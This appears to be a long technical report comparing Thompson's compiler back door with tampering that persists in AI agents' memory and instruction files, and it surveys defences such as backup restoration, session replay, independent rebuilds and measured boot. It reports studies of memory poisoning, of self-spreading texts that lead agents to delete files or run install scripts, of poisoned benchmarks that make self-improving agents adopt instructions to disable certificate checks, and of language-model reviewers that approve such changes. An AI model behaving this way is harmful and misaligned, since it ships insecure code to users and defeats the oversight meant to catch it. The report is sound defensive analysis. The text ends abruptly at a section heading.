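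| Route to its successor | Compiles the next compiler | Trims the next `strip` | Writes files that the next session loads |
| What it passes on | Exact code | Exact code | Text, copied or reworded |
| What looks clean | The compiler's source | The source of every package | The file that the overseer has just restored |

Cleaning can fail in the case described in the last row. In Gadgil and colleagues' *Bad Memory* experiments, for example, an overseer who restored only the file of coding preferences would have left behind the copy of the package rule that GPT-5.2 had put in `AGENTS.md`. Add-on skills can cause the same problem. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), what a malicious skill writes into `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` usually remains after the user removes the skill, and the agent has no way to tell such an entry from one the user wrote.

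*Zombie Agents* (2026) found that routine tidying of an agent's memory (shortening it, summarising it and ranking entries by relevance) did not reliably remove planted malicious instructions. The agents could still appear useful on normal tasks. *MemoryGraft* (2025) planted false records of past successes, which contained no explicit harmful instruction to spot, and concluded that the records keep affecting the agent until someone cleans or rebuilds its memory.

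Cleaning is harder when the agent has built on the planted material. Some agents write reusable skills from their own experience and consult old skills when writing new ones, so one bad skill can affect many later ones. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) found that removing the original skill leaves its descendants behind. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every descendant as well recovered more, but not all of it. Doing so required a complete list of descendants, which a real overseer would rarely have. The list is hard to compile because a summary may share no wording with its source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says it is an open problem for an agent to prove that deleted text no longer influences it.

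These are mostly cases of leftover influence, which is weaker than Thompson's attack. A leftover note remains because nobody removed it, whereas Thompson's compiler reinserted the back door after someone had removed every trace of it from the source. Ordinary malware can also restore itself to an agent's settings after being removed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the Mini Shai-Hulud worm searched the disk for other projects and copied its start-up hooks into them, so cleaning one project left the others ready to run it again. The worm's own code did the copying, without help from a model.

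### Poisoned tests for agents that modify themselves

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether an attacker could get an agent to write the harmful instruction itself. They used three research systems that improve themselves in rounds: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. In each round, or *generation*, the agent attempts a benchmark, a set of coding tasks with automatic tests. It then studies the results and changes its own tools or instructions to score better. The underlying model stays the same.

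The attacker in this study controlled only the benchmark and had no access to the agent's files. Each of the five tasks in the poisoned benchmark was to write a function that fetches a page over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Such a function normally checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. The test servers had invalid certificates, so the agent could pass only by turning the check off. A clean benchmark was identical except that its servers had valid certificates.

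After several generations, the researchers gave each evolved agent ten new tasks, three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public addresses with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to switch anything off. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions switched something off anyway, with one figure for each run.

| System | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
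|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | None reported |
| DGM, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| DGM, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| DGM, modified | Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | None reported |

In Hyperagents, the part that makes improvements added a line to the coding agent's standing guidelines telling it to disable certificate checks. The line appeared by the third generation in one run and by the second in the other. SICA added similar directives. One seemed to apply only to self-signed certificates, the kind the test servers used, but the model applied it everywhere.

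The habit also carried over to tasks that looked quite different, such as writing a function that installs a package or fetches a user's picture, where the web request is only a small part of the work. Both Hyperagents agents disabled the check in 15 of 15 solutions to these tasks. The unevolved agents never disabled it.

The 30 solutions in each run all come from a single evolved agent with a single bad instruction, so each row reflects only one or two independent attempts at poisoning. The attack failed with other weaknesses that the researchers tried early on, such as leaving out an access check. It worked best when the insecure code was an idiom the model already knew and the resulting program still ran normally. The attack was less successful on a second benchmark, where it led agents to skip the signature check on login tokens in 43 of 48 solutions for the modified DGM, 35 for Hyperagents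 and 15 for SICA.

The attack also did not work on the DGM as its developers released it. The DGM's prompt tells it to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno rewrote part of that prompt so they could study the later steps of the attack. They acknowledge that the change was substantial, and a real attacker in their scenario could not have made it. The original prompt seems to have protected the DGM by accident, since its developers were trying to prevent over-specialisation.

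### Further evolution and the review committee

Thompson's back door survived a rebuild from clean source. The nearest equivalent here is to let a contaminated agent continue evolving without the poison. Roesner and Kohno did this with one agent from each system, using four different benchmarks. The table again gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30.

| Benchmark for further evolution | DGM, modified | SICA | Hyperagents |
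|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One built to counter this particular poison | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version had no effect because code that skips the certificate check still works on a server with a valid certificate, so the agent kept its score and had no reason to change its instruction. The failure of the security benchmark is more worrying. Its certificate task didn't mention HTTPS, and without that cue the agent used the bad component only about half the time. The agent could therefore pass the task by luck and still write insecure code whenever a task mentioned HTTPS.

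Only the last benchmark helped, and the researchers could write it because they knew exactly what the poisoned instruction was and what triggered it. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA rewrote it so that the check stayed on by default, which made all 30 solutions safe but left the instruction in the agent. The DGM developed a second, safe tool but kept the old one and used the old one in 8 of 30 solutions.

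SICA also has a safeguard that might have caught the change. Three language-model reviewers, each with a different prompt, examine every proposed self-modification before it takes effect. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed making the disabled check "universal and unconditional". Their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the system that proposes changes called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The reviewers then asked for simpler guidance, and the unconditional instruction stayed in the final agent.

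The researchers then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto any change that weakened security. In the first generation it approved the change, reasoning that the insecure setting applied only to test environments and that the agent would otherwise fail. Half of the new solutions were insecure. In the next generation it objected, and all of the new solutions were secure. The trial was small, but it suggests that a reviewer that sees the score at stake can adopt the same reasoning as the agent under review. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the benchmark score.

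The result resembles Thompson's in that later versions of the agent inherited a flaw from earlier ones after its source was gone. But the mechanism is simpler, because the bad instruction couldn't copy itself and wasn't hidden. It persisted because each generation started from the previous one's files and nothing in the clean benchmark gave the agent a reason to delete it. A person who read the guidelines with security in mind could have found it in minutes. The experiments tested whether further evolution would remove the instruction, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if someone deleted it.

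### Text that asks agents to pass it on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies text that contains an instruction to copy itself. Its main experiment uses a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw. Each agent has its own isolated computer with two files, a `MEMORY.md` that starts empty and a `SOUL.md` that loads into the system prompt. The agents exchange messages in pairs. After each session the harness wipes the context, so an agent keeps only what it has written to its files.

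The researchers planted a text in the first agent's `SOUL.md` and ran a batch of meetings between that agent and clean ones. A language model judged whether each clean agent's files now contained the text's message and were likely to make the agent spread it further. The newly infected agents then met another set of clean agents, and so on. Each step is called a *hop*. To find texts that spread, the researchers had a language model write many variants, kept those that did best over two hops, and had the model vary them again.

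One group of texts told the agent to perform an action, ranging from saving an advertisement for a made-up cryptocurrency to deleting files from the user's home folder. The infection rate for this group dipped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. The file that held the text mattered a great deal:

| Where the spreading agent held the text | Share of infected agents | Meetings that infected the other agent |
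|---|---|---|
| `SOUL.md` of the first agent, planted by the researchers | – | 61% |
| `SOUL.md` of a later agent | 88% | 55% |
| Another file of a later agent | 12% | 17% |

A text spreads through a population if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If the text has a 55 percent chance of spreading at each meeting, an agent needs two meetings to pass that threshold, and at 17 percent it needs six. Agents that had the text in a file outside the system prompt usually failed to spread it because they never brought it up. They started with a clean system prompt and either missed the instruction or dismissed it. This supports distinguishing files that are loaded automatically from files that are only referenced.

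Another group of texts promoted an ideology, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed these for up to ten hops. In some chains the text kept spreading just as well but lost its original message. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the technical infrastructure the agents ran on. Agents retold the message in their own words and mixed it with the default contents of `SOUL.md`, losing some of it each time. The variants that kept their content tended to include an order to copy part of the text word for word. The researchers compare these variants to quines, the programs of Thompson's first stage, with the agent taking the place of the computer.

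Harmful content generally spread less well. None of the ideologies that the researchers class as misaligned, such as AI supremacy, spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, though they could spread with Gemini 3 Flash. A text designed to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku and had some success on Gemini. But texts that told agents to delete files or run an unknown install script spread on Haiku, because they presented the action as routine maintenance. The package rule in the *Bad Memory* experiments succeeded with Opus 4.7 in a similar way.

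The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the planted text even when it was in the agent's own `SOUL.md`, then removed the text and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, so greater capability doesn't guarantee resistance.

The simplest defence was also the most effective. The researchers added a paragraph to the clean agents' `SOUL.md` warning about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", and infections fell almost to zero. The warning still worked when they evolved new texts specifically to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its file. However, the clean agents had the warning before they saw the text, and the attacker could reach them only by sending messages. Someone who can edit `SOUL.md` directly, as in a level 1 compromise, can delete the warning in the same edit.

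The text also spreads easily in the chain because the agents start with little to do and a partner waiting to talk. When the researchers gave them coding tasks, infected agents often focused on the work and didn't pass the message on. In a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same method produced no text that spread by persuasion alone. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread such text but no evidence that any had been very successful.

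### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

An agent's instructions resemble Thompson's compiler in that tampering can pass from one version to the next. An altered agent can write what its successor loads, and an overseer who inspects or restores only one file can miss the copy that passes the tampering on. The instructions are easier to deal with than the compiler in four other respects.

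An agent's instructions are text that people can read, whereas Thompson's back door was in a binary, and reviewing the clean source code would not have revealed it. In Hyperagents, the line that disabled certificate checks was in plain English in the agent's own guidelines. But being able to read the text helps only if the reader recognises the problem, and SICA's three reviewers read their version and approved it. Some memory systems also store numerical representations of the text, which people can't read.

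A compromised compiler inserts the same bytes every time it matches its target, but a model may paraphrase a planted instruction, forget it or refuse to copy it, so many planted instructions will disappear. Paraphrasing can also help the attacker, because an overseer who searches the other files for the original sentence won't find a reworded copy. Rewriting a few lines of source could have broken Thompson's attack, which relied on an exact match, but a model can follow an instruction to preserve a note even after someone has reorganised every file.

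The most important difference is that the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay fixed. In Thompson's attack, the compiler itself was corrupt, so clean source code produced a corrupt program. In a level 1 compromise, the model that reads the files is the same one everybody else uses. If the next session starts from clean text with a clean loader, nothing remains to put the planted instruction back. That would change if someone trained a new model on the agent's output, or if the tampering had reached the loader or anything below it.

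Deletion from outside the agent can therefore work. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested whether an overseer could restore an agent's files from a backup after an attack. When the backup was stored where the agent could not reach it, the restored files were byte-for-byte identical to the originals after all eight attacks. When the agent could reach the backup, restoration still repaired ordinary corruption but failed if the attack also destroyed the backup. Thompson's victims could recover this way only if they had kept a compiler from before the attack and knew how old it had to be.

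The overseer has to stop the agent and then restore everything at once. A running session still has the planted text in its context and could write it back. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that when agents exchange messages, an overseer might have to reset most of the infected agents together, or those still infected could reinfect the others.

Restoring a backup also discards legitimate work. In *Self-State Attacks*, every successful restoration in the main test removed the one genuine update made since the backup. The typical session changed one of the agent's files, so restoring a backup that is weeks old could lose a lot of legitimate work. Selective repair avoids some of this loss but is less dependable. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested it on 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model. Repair removed the malicious memory in 86.3 percent of the successfully poisoned cases, but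 it both removed the malicious memory and preserved the legitimate ones in only 56.1 percent. A record of where each entry came from would make it easier to separate malicious entries from legitimate ones.

The comparison becomes closer again when an agent writes software for its own harness. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code already writes much of the code for its own later versions, with people reviewing the result. A back door introduced this way would be a level 2 compromise. Restoring `CLAUDE.md` and `MEMORY.md` would not remove it, and the altered harness could help write the harness's next version.

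## Diverse double-compiling: comparing with an independent rebuild

Restoring a backup works only if someone kept a clean copy from before the attack. A user with only a suspect compiler and its source code can't do that, and rebuilding the compiler with itself proves little, because Thompson's back door survives the rebuild. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer briefly suggested using a second, unrelated compiler as a check. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed the suggestion into a full method, proved that it works under stated assumptions and ran it on real compilers.

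The same idea could be applied to an agent by rebuilding a suspect memory file, or repeating a suspect session, using something the attacker has not touched, and then comparing the results. How useful that comparison is depends on how far the reasons Wheeler's method works also apply to agents.

### The procedure

Two correct compilers normally turn the same source code into different bytes, but the resulting programs should behave the same. If the source code prints the result of 2 + 2, both versions print 4. A compiler is itself a program, and its output is other programs. So if two different compilers each compile the source of a third, the two results will have different bytes, but they should produce identical output when given the same input.

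The procedure uses these symbols, with c(s, x) standing for the output of compiling source s with compiler x:

- **cA** is the compiler under test, a binary that may be corrupt. **sA** is the source code it supposedly came from.
- **cP** is the parent, the compiler that supposedly produced cA. **sP** is the parent's source, which is often an older version of sA or the same as sA.
- **cT** is the trusted compiler, which has a separate origin.

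The overseer then takes four steps:

1. Repeat the supplier's own build, c(sA, cP), and confirm that the result is cA. A corrupt compiler can pass this step too. It serves as a control, because a failure means that the overseer has not reproduced the original conditions.
2. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
3. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
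4. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

Both stage1 and cP come from sP, so they should behave the same even though their bytes differ. Each compiles sA, and the outputs, stage2 and cA, should match bit for bit. If cP had a back door like Thompson's, it would have inserted it into cA. The trusted compiler built stage1 from clean source, so stage1 has no back door to insert, and stage2 will differ from cA. In Thompson's case, even the file sizes should have differed.

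The method has three main assumptions. The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The overseer must have both pieces of source code, and the trusted compiler must be able to compile sP, including any non-standard language features in it. The trusted compiler, the computer it runs on and the tool that makes the comparison must all be free of the same attack. The trusted compiler can be slow, lack most features or even contain some other back door, provided that nothing in it affects these compilations.

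To pass the check, an attacker has to put matching back doors in both compilers without knowing which second compiler the overseer will use. The overseer can choose it after the attack, repeat the check with several compilers, or write a small one in private.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that if stage2 and cA are identical and the assumptions hold, cA corresponds exactly to sA, so the binary contains nothing that is missing from its source. He also proved that stage2 and cA will always match under normal conditions if the compiler is sound. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption has failed, but it doesn't show which one.

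A match does not show that the source is harmless. If someone has written a back door openly into sA, both binaries will contain it and still match. Wheeler notes in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the method would not typically have detected the telemetry calls that one version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly added to the programs it compiled. A match lets the overseer ignore the binary, but someone still has to review the source.

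### Tests on four compilers

Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, on two Lisp compilers, and on the C compiler in GCC, a large, widely used collection of compilers. One of the Lisp compilers was deliberately corrupt.

| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Causes of early mismatches | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22 | GCC | A bug in tcc and two bytes that tcc never set | Identical after fixes to tcc |
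| Lisp, sound | GNU Clisp | None reported | Identical |
| Lisp, deliberately corrupt | GNU Clisp | The back door | Different, as it should be |
| GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's compiler | An incomplete rebuild of a support library | Identical after a corrected build |

The corrupt Lisp compiler produced altered code whenever it compiled a program called `login`. It could also reproduce itself from the sound compiler's source, so an ordinary rebuild would not have exposed it. Diverse double-compiling detected the corruption, and a line-by-line comparison of the two outputs led directly to the code about `login`.

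The early mismatches on tcc and GCC came from a compiler bug and details of the build process, not from an attack. The bug made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. GCC's build process reused part of a library that its documentation said it would recompile, and tracing this took a long time. The name of the build folder also ended up inside the GCC binary, so both builds had to use the same folder name.

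The GCC test shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it didn't verify a binary that people were using. Attempts to reproduce the version in the Fedora distribution of Linux failed because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it made that version, so Wheeler built a new binary to test.

Developers later applied the method to GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. They used three Linux distributions, each with a different version of GCC, and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the trusted compilers were all versions of GCC and the distributions share many components.

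### What plays each part for an agent

Checking an agent's harness needs no new method, because the harness is ordinary software. If its source is available, an overseer can rebuild it independently and compare the result with the installed program. This would expose an altered harness program at level 2, but not an altered setting or hook, since those are not part of the build.

For the text and the model's behaviour, the overseer could try three versions of the idea:

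| Part | Diverse double-compiling | Rebuilding memory | Replaying a session | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect item | Compiler binary | Memory file | Recorded outputs | One model's answer |
| Source | The compiler's source code | Raw session logs | Recorded inputs and approved instructions | The task |
| Independent part | Second compiler | Different model with clean instructions | Separate loader, same model | Other models |
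| Comparison | Bit for bit | By meaning | Bit for bit, if the model's output is repeatable | By meaning or probability |

Using a different model for the rebuild loses an important step in Wheeler's procedure. There, the trusted compiler only builds stage1, which then compiles sA as the parent compiler would, and it is stage1's output that is compared with the suspect binary. A second model can't build a copy of the first from its source, because a model's behaviour comes from its training. It has to write the memory entry or answer in its own words. Expecting that text to match the first model's is like compiling sA directly with cT and expecting the result to match cA, which Wheeler repeatedly warns against.

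### Rebuilding memory from the session logs

Suppose the harness logs each session, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of every tool. The overseer gives the logs to a different model, with clean instructions on what to save, and compares the new memory entries with the existing ones.

This should expose text that never came from a session. In the Cisco attack, an installation script wrote directly to the memory files. The log would show the agent installing a package but not the bad security advice, so the rebuilt memory should lack it. The overseer needs logs that the script couldn't alter. They also have to go back further than the transcripts Claude Code keeps, or the source of an old entry may no longer exist.

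The rebuild will also differ from an honest memory file. Two models may save different facts, combine them differently or state a preference more or less strongly. Suppose a file has 200 honest entries, and the rebuild has an entry with the same meaning for 90 percent of them. The overseer then has 20 differences to inspect, none of which involves an attack. If someone has planted one entry that the rebuild lacks, there are 21 differences, and an overseer who has time to read only five, chosen at random, has a 24 percent chance of finding the planted one.

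The table shows how this changes with the rate of agreement. The last column assumes that disagreements are independent of each other.

| Agreement on honest entries | False differences among 200 entries | Chance that an honest file matches completely |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Requiring a complete match is therefore useless as a test unless the agreement rate is extremely high. The overseer can raise that rate by accepting looser matches, but a small change in wording may be the attack. For example, a looser test might match "Keep API keys out of the shared configuration file" with "Keep API keys in the shared configuration file", which has nearly the same wording but the opposite meaning.

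Software builds have a similar fallback, which Wheeler calls a semantically equivalent build. It allows differences that should not affect what the program does, such as a new timestamp or an extra file the program never reads. Tools can list many such differences in advance, but no comparable list exists for memory entries, because almost any word in a note could affect what the model does later.

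The overseer can save time by examining entries that have no basis in the logs before those that the second model left out as too trivial to save. This requires tracing entries to their origins, which is a separate check from comparing the two finished files.

### Replaying a session with the approved instructions

A replay uses the same model but a separate program to load its instructions. The overseer records all of a session's inputs and the model's outputs. The separate loader then puts the approved instructions into a fresh context, adds the recorded inputs and sends the result to the model. If the original session used the approved instructions, the outputs should match.

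This version is closest to Wheeler's procedure. The approved instructions correspond to sP, the overseer's loader to cT, and the recorded inputs to sA. Together with the model, the instructions and loader produce an agent that should behave like the original, as stage1 should behave like cP. The model corresponds to the machine on which both compilers run.

The overseer should replay one step at a time, giving the model the recorded history up to that step and comparing only its next output with the recorded one. Each new step starts from the recorded history, even if the previous outputs differed. Otherwise, if the replayed model opened a different file at the second step, the recorded results from the third step onwards would no longer match its actions.

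When an overseer already has the bytes of each request, comparing the instructions in them with the approved files takes less work than a replay. But a replay can show whether an altered line changed what the agent did, which helps after an attack. It might also expose changes inside the hosted service, which the recorded bytes do not cover.

### Why the same input gives different output

A model assigns a score, called a *logit*, to each possible next token. The software that runs the model usually picks among the high-scoring tokens at random. An overseer can remove this randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token or by fixing the starting point of the random number generator. The output may still change from run to run because the logits themselves change.

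Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can affect the result. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Computing one token takes a vast number of additions. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

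In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to *batching*. A server processes requests from several users together, and its low-level routines, called *kernels*, add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. One user's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. According to a passage from the lab's post quoted by Willison (2025), this also happens on servers without graphics chips.

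The lab wrote kernels that compute in the same order for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with these kernels, the model Qwen3-8B gave bit-identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but that the basic implementation reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent. Later methods make this slowdown easier to avoid. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56 percent, and proposed generating text the fast way, checking it, and redoing only the parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) fixes batch sizes instead of changing the kernels, and reports throughput 15 to 324 percent higher than with batch-invariant methods.

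Servers also vary their work in ways other than batching. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference (running a trained model) as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and random starting point always give bitwise-identical logits at each position. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models, under several kinds of variation.

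One of these tests closely resembles a replay. The researchers had a model generate a response token by token, then supplied the same text as a prompt and compared the logits at each position. The table shows how many of the 384 pairs matched. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention, one of the main operations in a language model.

| Serving program | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
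| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

An overseer who replayed a session on Gemma with either of the established programs would have seen the logits differ in at least half of the comparisons, even with no attack. The text would match more often, because some differences in the logits don't change the chosen token. Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It comes with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and stored results do not affect the logits.

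Exact replay is therefore possible, but only if the model's weights, the number format and any hardware or software that affects the values stay the same. A different type of chip or a routine software update can break the match. A customer of a hosted model usually controls none of this. *LLM-42* describes deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification.

This creates a difficulty at level 4. If the overseer replays a session on the same hosted service, an intruder who adds text to every request will also add it to the replay, and the outputs may match. If the model's weights are public, the overseer could run the replay on a separate machine. But the more that machine differs from the original, the less likely the outputs are to match bit for bit, even when nothing is wrong. Wheeler can vary the machine freely because a compiler's output should not depend on the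 machine it runs on.

A match also doesn't prove that the instructions are unaltered. If an altered instruction applies only to one customer and the recorded session involved another, the replay may produce the same text as the original. Comparing logits would be more sensitive because they depend on all the text in the context, so an extra line would almost certainly change some of their bits even if the chosen tokens stayed the same. But someone would have to save the logits during the original session, and normally only whoever runs the model can do that.

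### Asking several models to do the same task

Deterministic inference doesn't help when the models are different, because each model repeats its own answer exactly but the answers still differ. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes measuring how plausible each answer is according to the other models. The paper is about a code-writing model with a back door in its weights, but an overseer could apply the idea to an agent with altered instructions.

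Several models write code for the same request. For a piece of code x with n tokens, each other model M computes an average log probability:

L(x, M) = (1/n) × the sum, over all tokens in x, of log P(token | the tokens before it, M)

L(x, M) is higher when x resembles code that model M would have written. The score of x is minus the average of L(x, M) over all models except the one that wrote x, and the system selects the code with the lowest score. If one compromised model inserts something malicious, the insertion should be unlikely under the other models, which should give that code a higher, and therefore worse, score.

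McDanel's paper contains no experiments, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It explicitly assumes that the models have diverse origins and that the malicious part is large relative to the whole piece of code.

The assumption about size is a serious restriction. If ten tokens in a 500-token piece of code are malicious, and the other models give each of them a log probability 5 lower than an ordinary token's, the score rises by 10 × 5 / 500, or 0.1. Harmless code in a slightly unusual style would raise the score by the same amount if every token's log probability were 0.1 lower. Scoring each line separately would make the malicious line stand out, but would also flag unusual but legitimate lines.

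Malicious code may not look unlikely to other models. The disabled certificate check in Roesner and Kohno's experiments, for example, was an idiom that models had already learned. The other models' instructions also affect the comparison. If they don't include the project's legitimate rules, code that follows those rules will look unlikely. If they include the same altered file that the suspect agent received, its malicious code may look normal.

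### Independent authors, shared mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among their outputs decides the result. The benefits depend on how often the versions fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions from one specification, without discussing the work with each other.

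Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and all the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But several versions failed on the same case far more often than expected, and on some cases eight failed. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

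Wheeler argues that this result doesn't undermine diverse double-compiling. Two programmers may easily make the same mistake over difficult geometry, but are very unlikely to write the same self-reproducing back door by accident. The check also involves only one input, the source code of the two compilers, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs had to handle a million. Wheeler accepts that two compilers could by chance compile that source with the same error, but considers this rare for mature compilers.

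The argument is persuasive for compilers but much weaker for an agent's memory. An attacker who wants to fool both compilers has to tamper with both. When the overseer rebuilds memory from logs, any malicious web page the agent read is in those logs, so it also becomes input to the second model. The attacker then needs only a text that misleads both models, not access to the second one.

The *Bad Memory* experiments suggest that whether a second model helps depends on the text. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI mostly accepted the package rule, so a second model would have been little help in catching it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 responded in opposite ways to the credit card rule, so comparing the two would probably have exposed it.

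Other studies have measured how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes one set of results from 71 models. When two of these models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

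*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still stronger agreement. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

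A second opinion can be useful even if it shares some mistakes with the first. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. The 69 programs came from combinations of five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed.

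All of these errors occurred without anyone trying to deceive the models. An overseer needs to know what share of the planted texts that fool the first model also fool a second. If that share were 60 percent, a rebuild would reveal only four in ten of the planted entries that entered memory through the logs, mixed in with the benign differences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that models from different vendors often learn from the same public data or derive from a common base. It recommends measuring their independence directly, and again whenever a model changes.

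Some ways of finding an independent compiler also fail for models. Wheeler suggests using a compiler much older than the one under test, because it is unlikely to contain an attack aimed at a program that did not yet exist. An older model doesn't give the same protection, because it can follow instructions written after it was built.

Changing what the second model reads may help more than changing the model. An overseer could rebuild memory from the user's messages alone, leaving out web pages, project files and tool output, so that an instruction planted in any of those could not influence the rebuild. The rebuild would also lack legitimate facts that the agent learned from those sources, such as which command runs a project's tests, so every entry based on such a fact would appear as a difference.

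## Measured boot: recording what is loaded before it runs

Replaying a session or rebuilding a memory file happens after the agent has acted on the text. An overseer who holds approved copies of the harness and its instructions can check sooner, by recording a hash of each item just before the agent uses it. This hash is called a *measurement*. PCs have carried a chip for storing measurements since the early 2000s, and *measured boot* uses it to record which software a computer loads as it starts.

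### A register that software can only add to

The record needs its own hardware because software can't reliably verify itself. As Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain, malicious software with the same privileges as an antivirus program can simply switch that program off. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip whose memory the rest of the computer can't write to directly. Its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so it only responds to commands and inspects nothing by itself. The software has to do the measuring, in a chain:

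1. At power-on, the processor runs a first piece of firmware, which should be write-protected so that nobody can replace it.
2. That code hashes the next piece of firmware, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts the piece it has hashed.
3. Each later piece does the same for its successor, up to the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) and the *kernel*, the core of the operating system.

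The TPM keeps the measurements in *platform configuration registers*. No program can set a register to a value of its choice. It can only *extend* the register, which the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines as:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each new value depends on the one before it, so a single 256-bit register can represent any number of measurements and their order. The registers that record start-up normally reset only when the computer restarts.

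Suppose an attacker has altered the boot loader. The firmware extends the register with the altered loader's hash before the loader runs, so the evidence is in the chip before the attacker's code can act. That code can send further measurements but can't remove earlier ones. To give the register the value it would have on a clean machine, the code would need a measurement that produces that value when hashed with the register's current value. With SHA-256, finding one would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. The altered loader can still record a false hash for the kernel it starts next, but an overseer who sees the wrong hash for the loader knows not to trust any measurement recorded after it.

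This protection doesn't cover the first piece of firmware. If someone replaces it, the replacement can send the hashes of a clean machine, including a false one for itself. The first firmware is therefore a *root of trust*, a component that the overseer has to trust without checking because every other check depends on it. According to the Trusted Computing Group, such components "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". The TPM is also a root of trust, since it stores and reports the measurements. The overseer has only indirect evidence about either, such as a manufacturer's certificate.

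### The log behind the number

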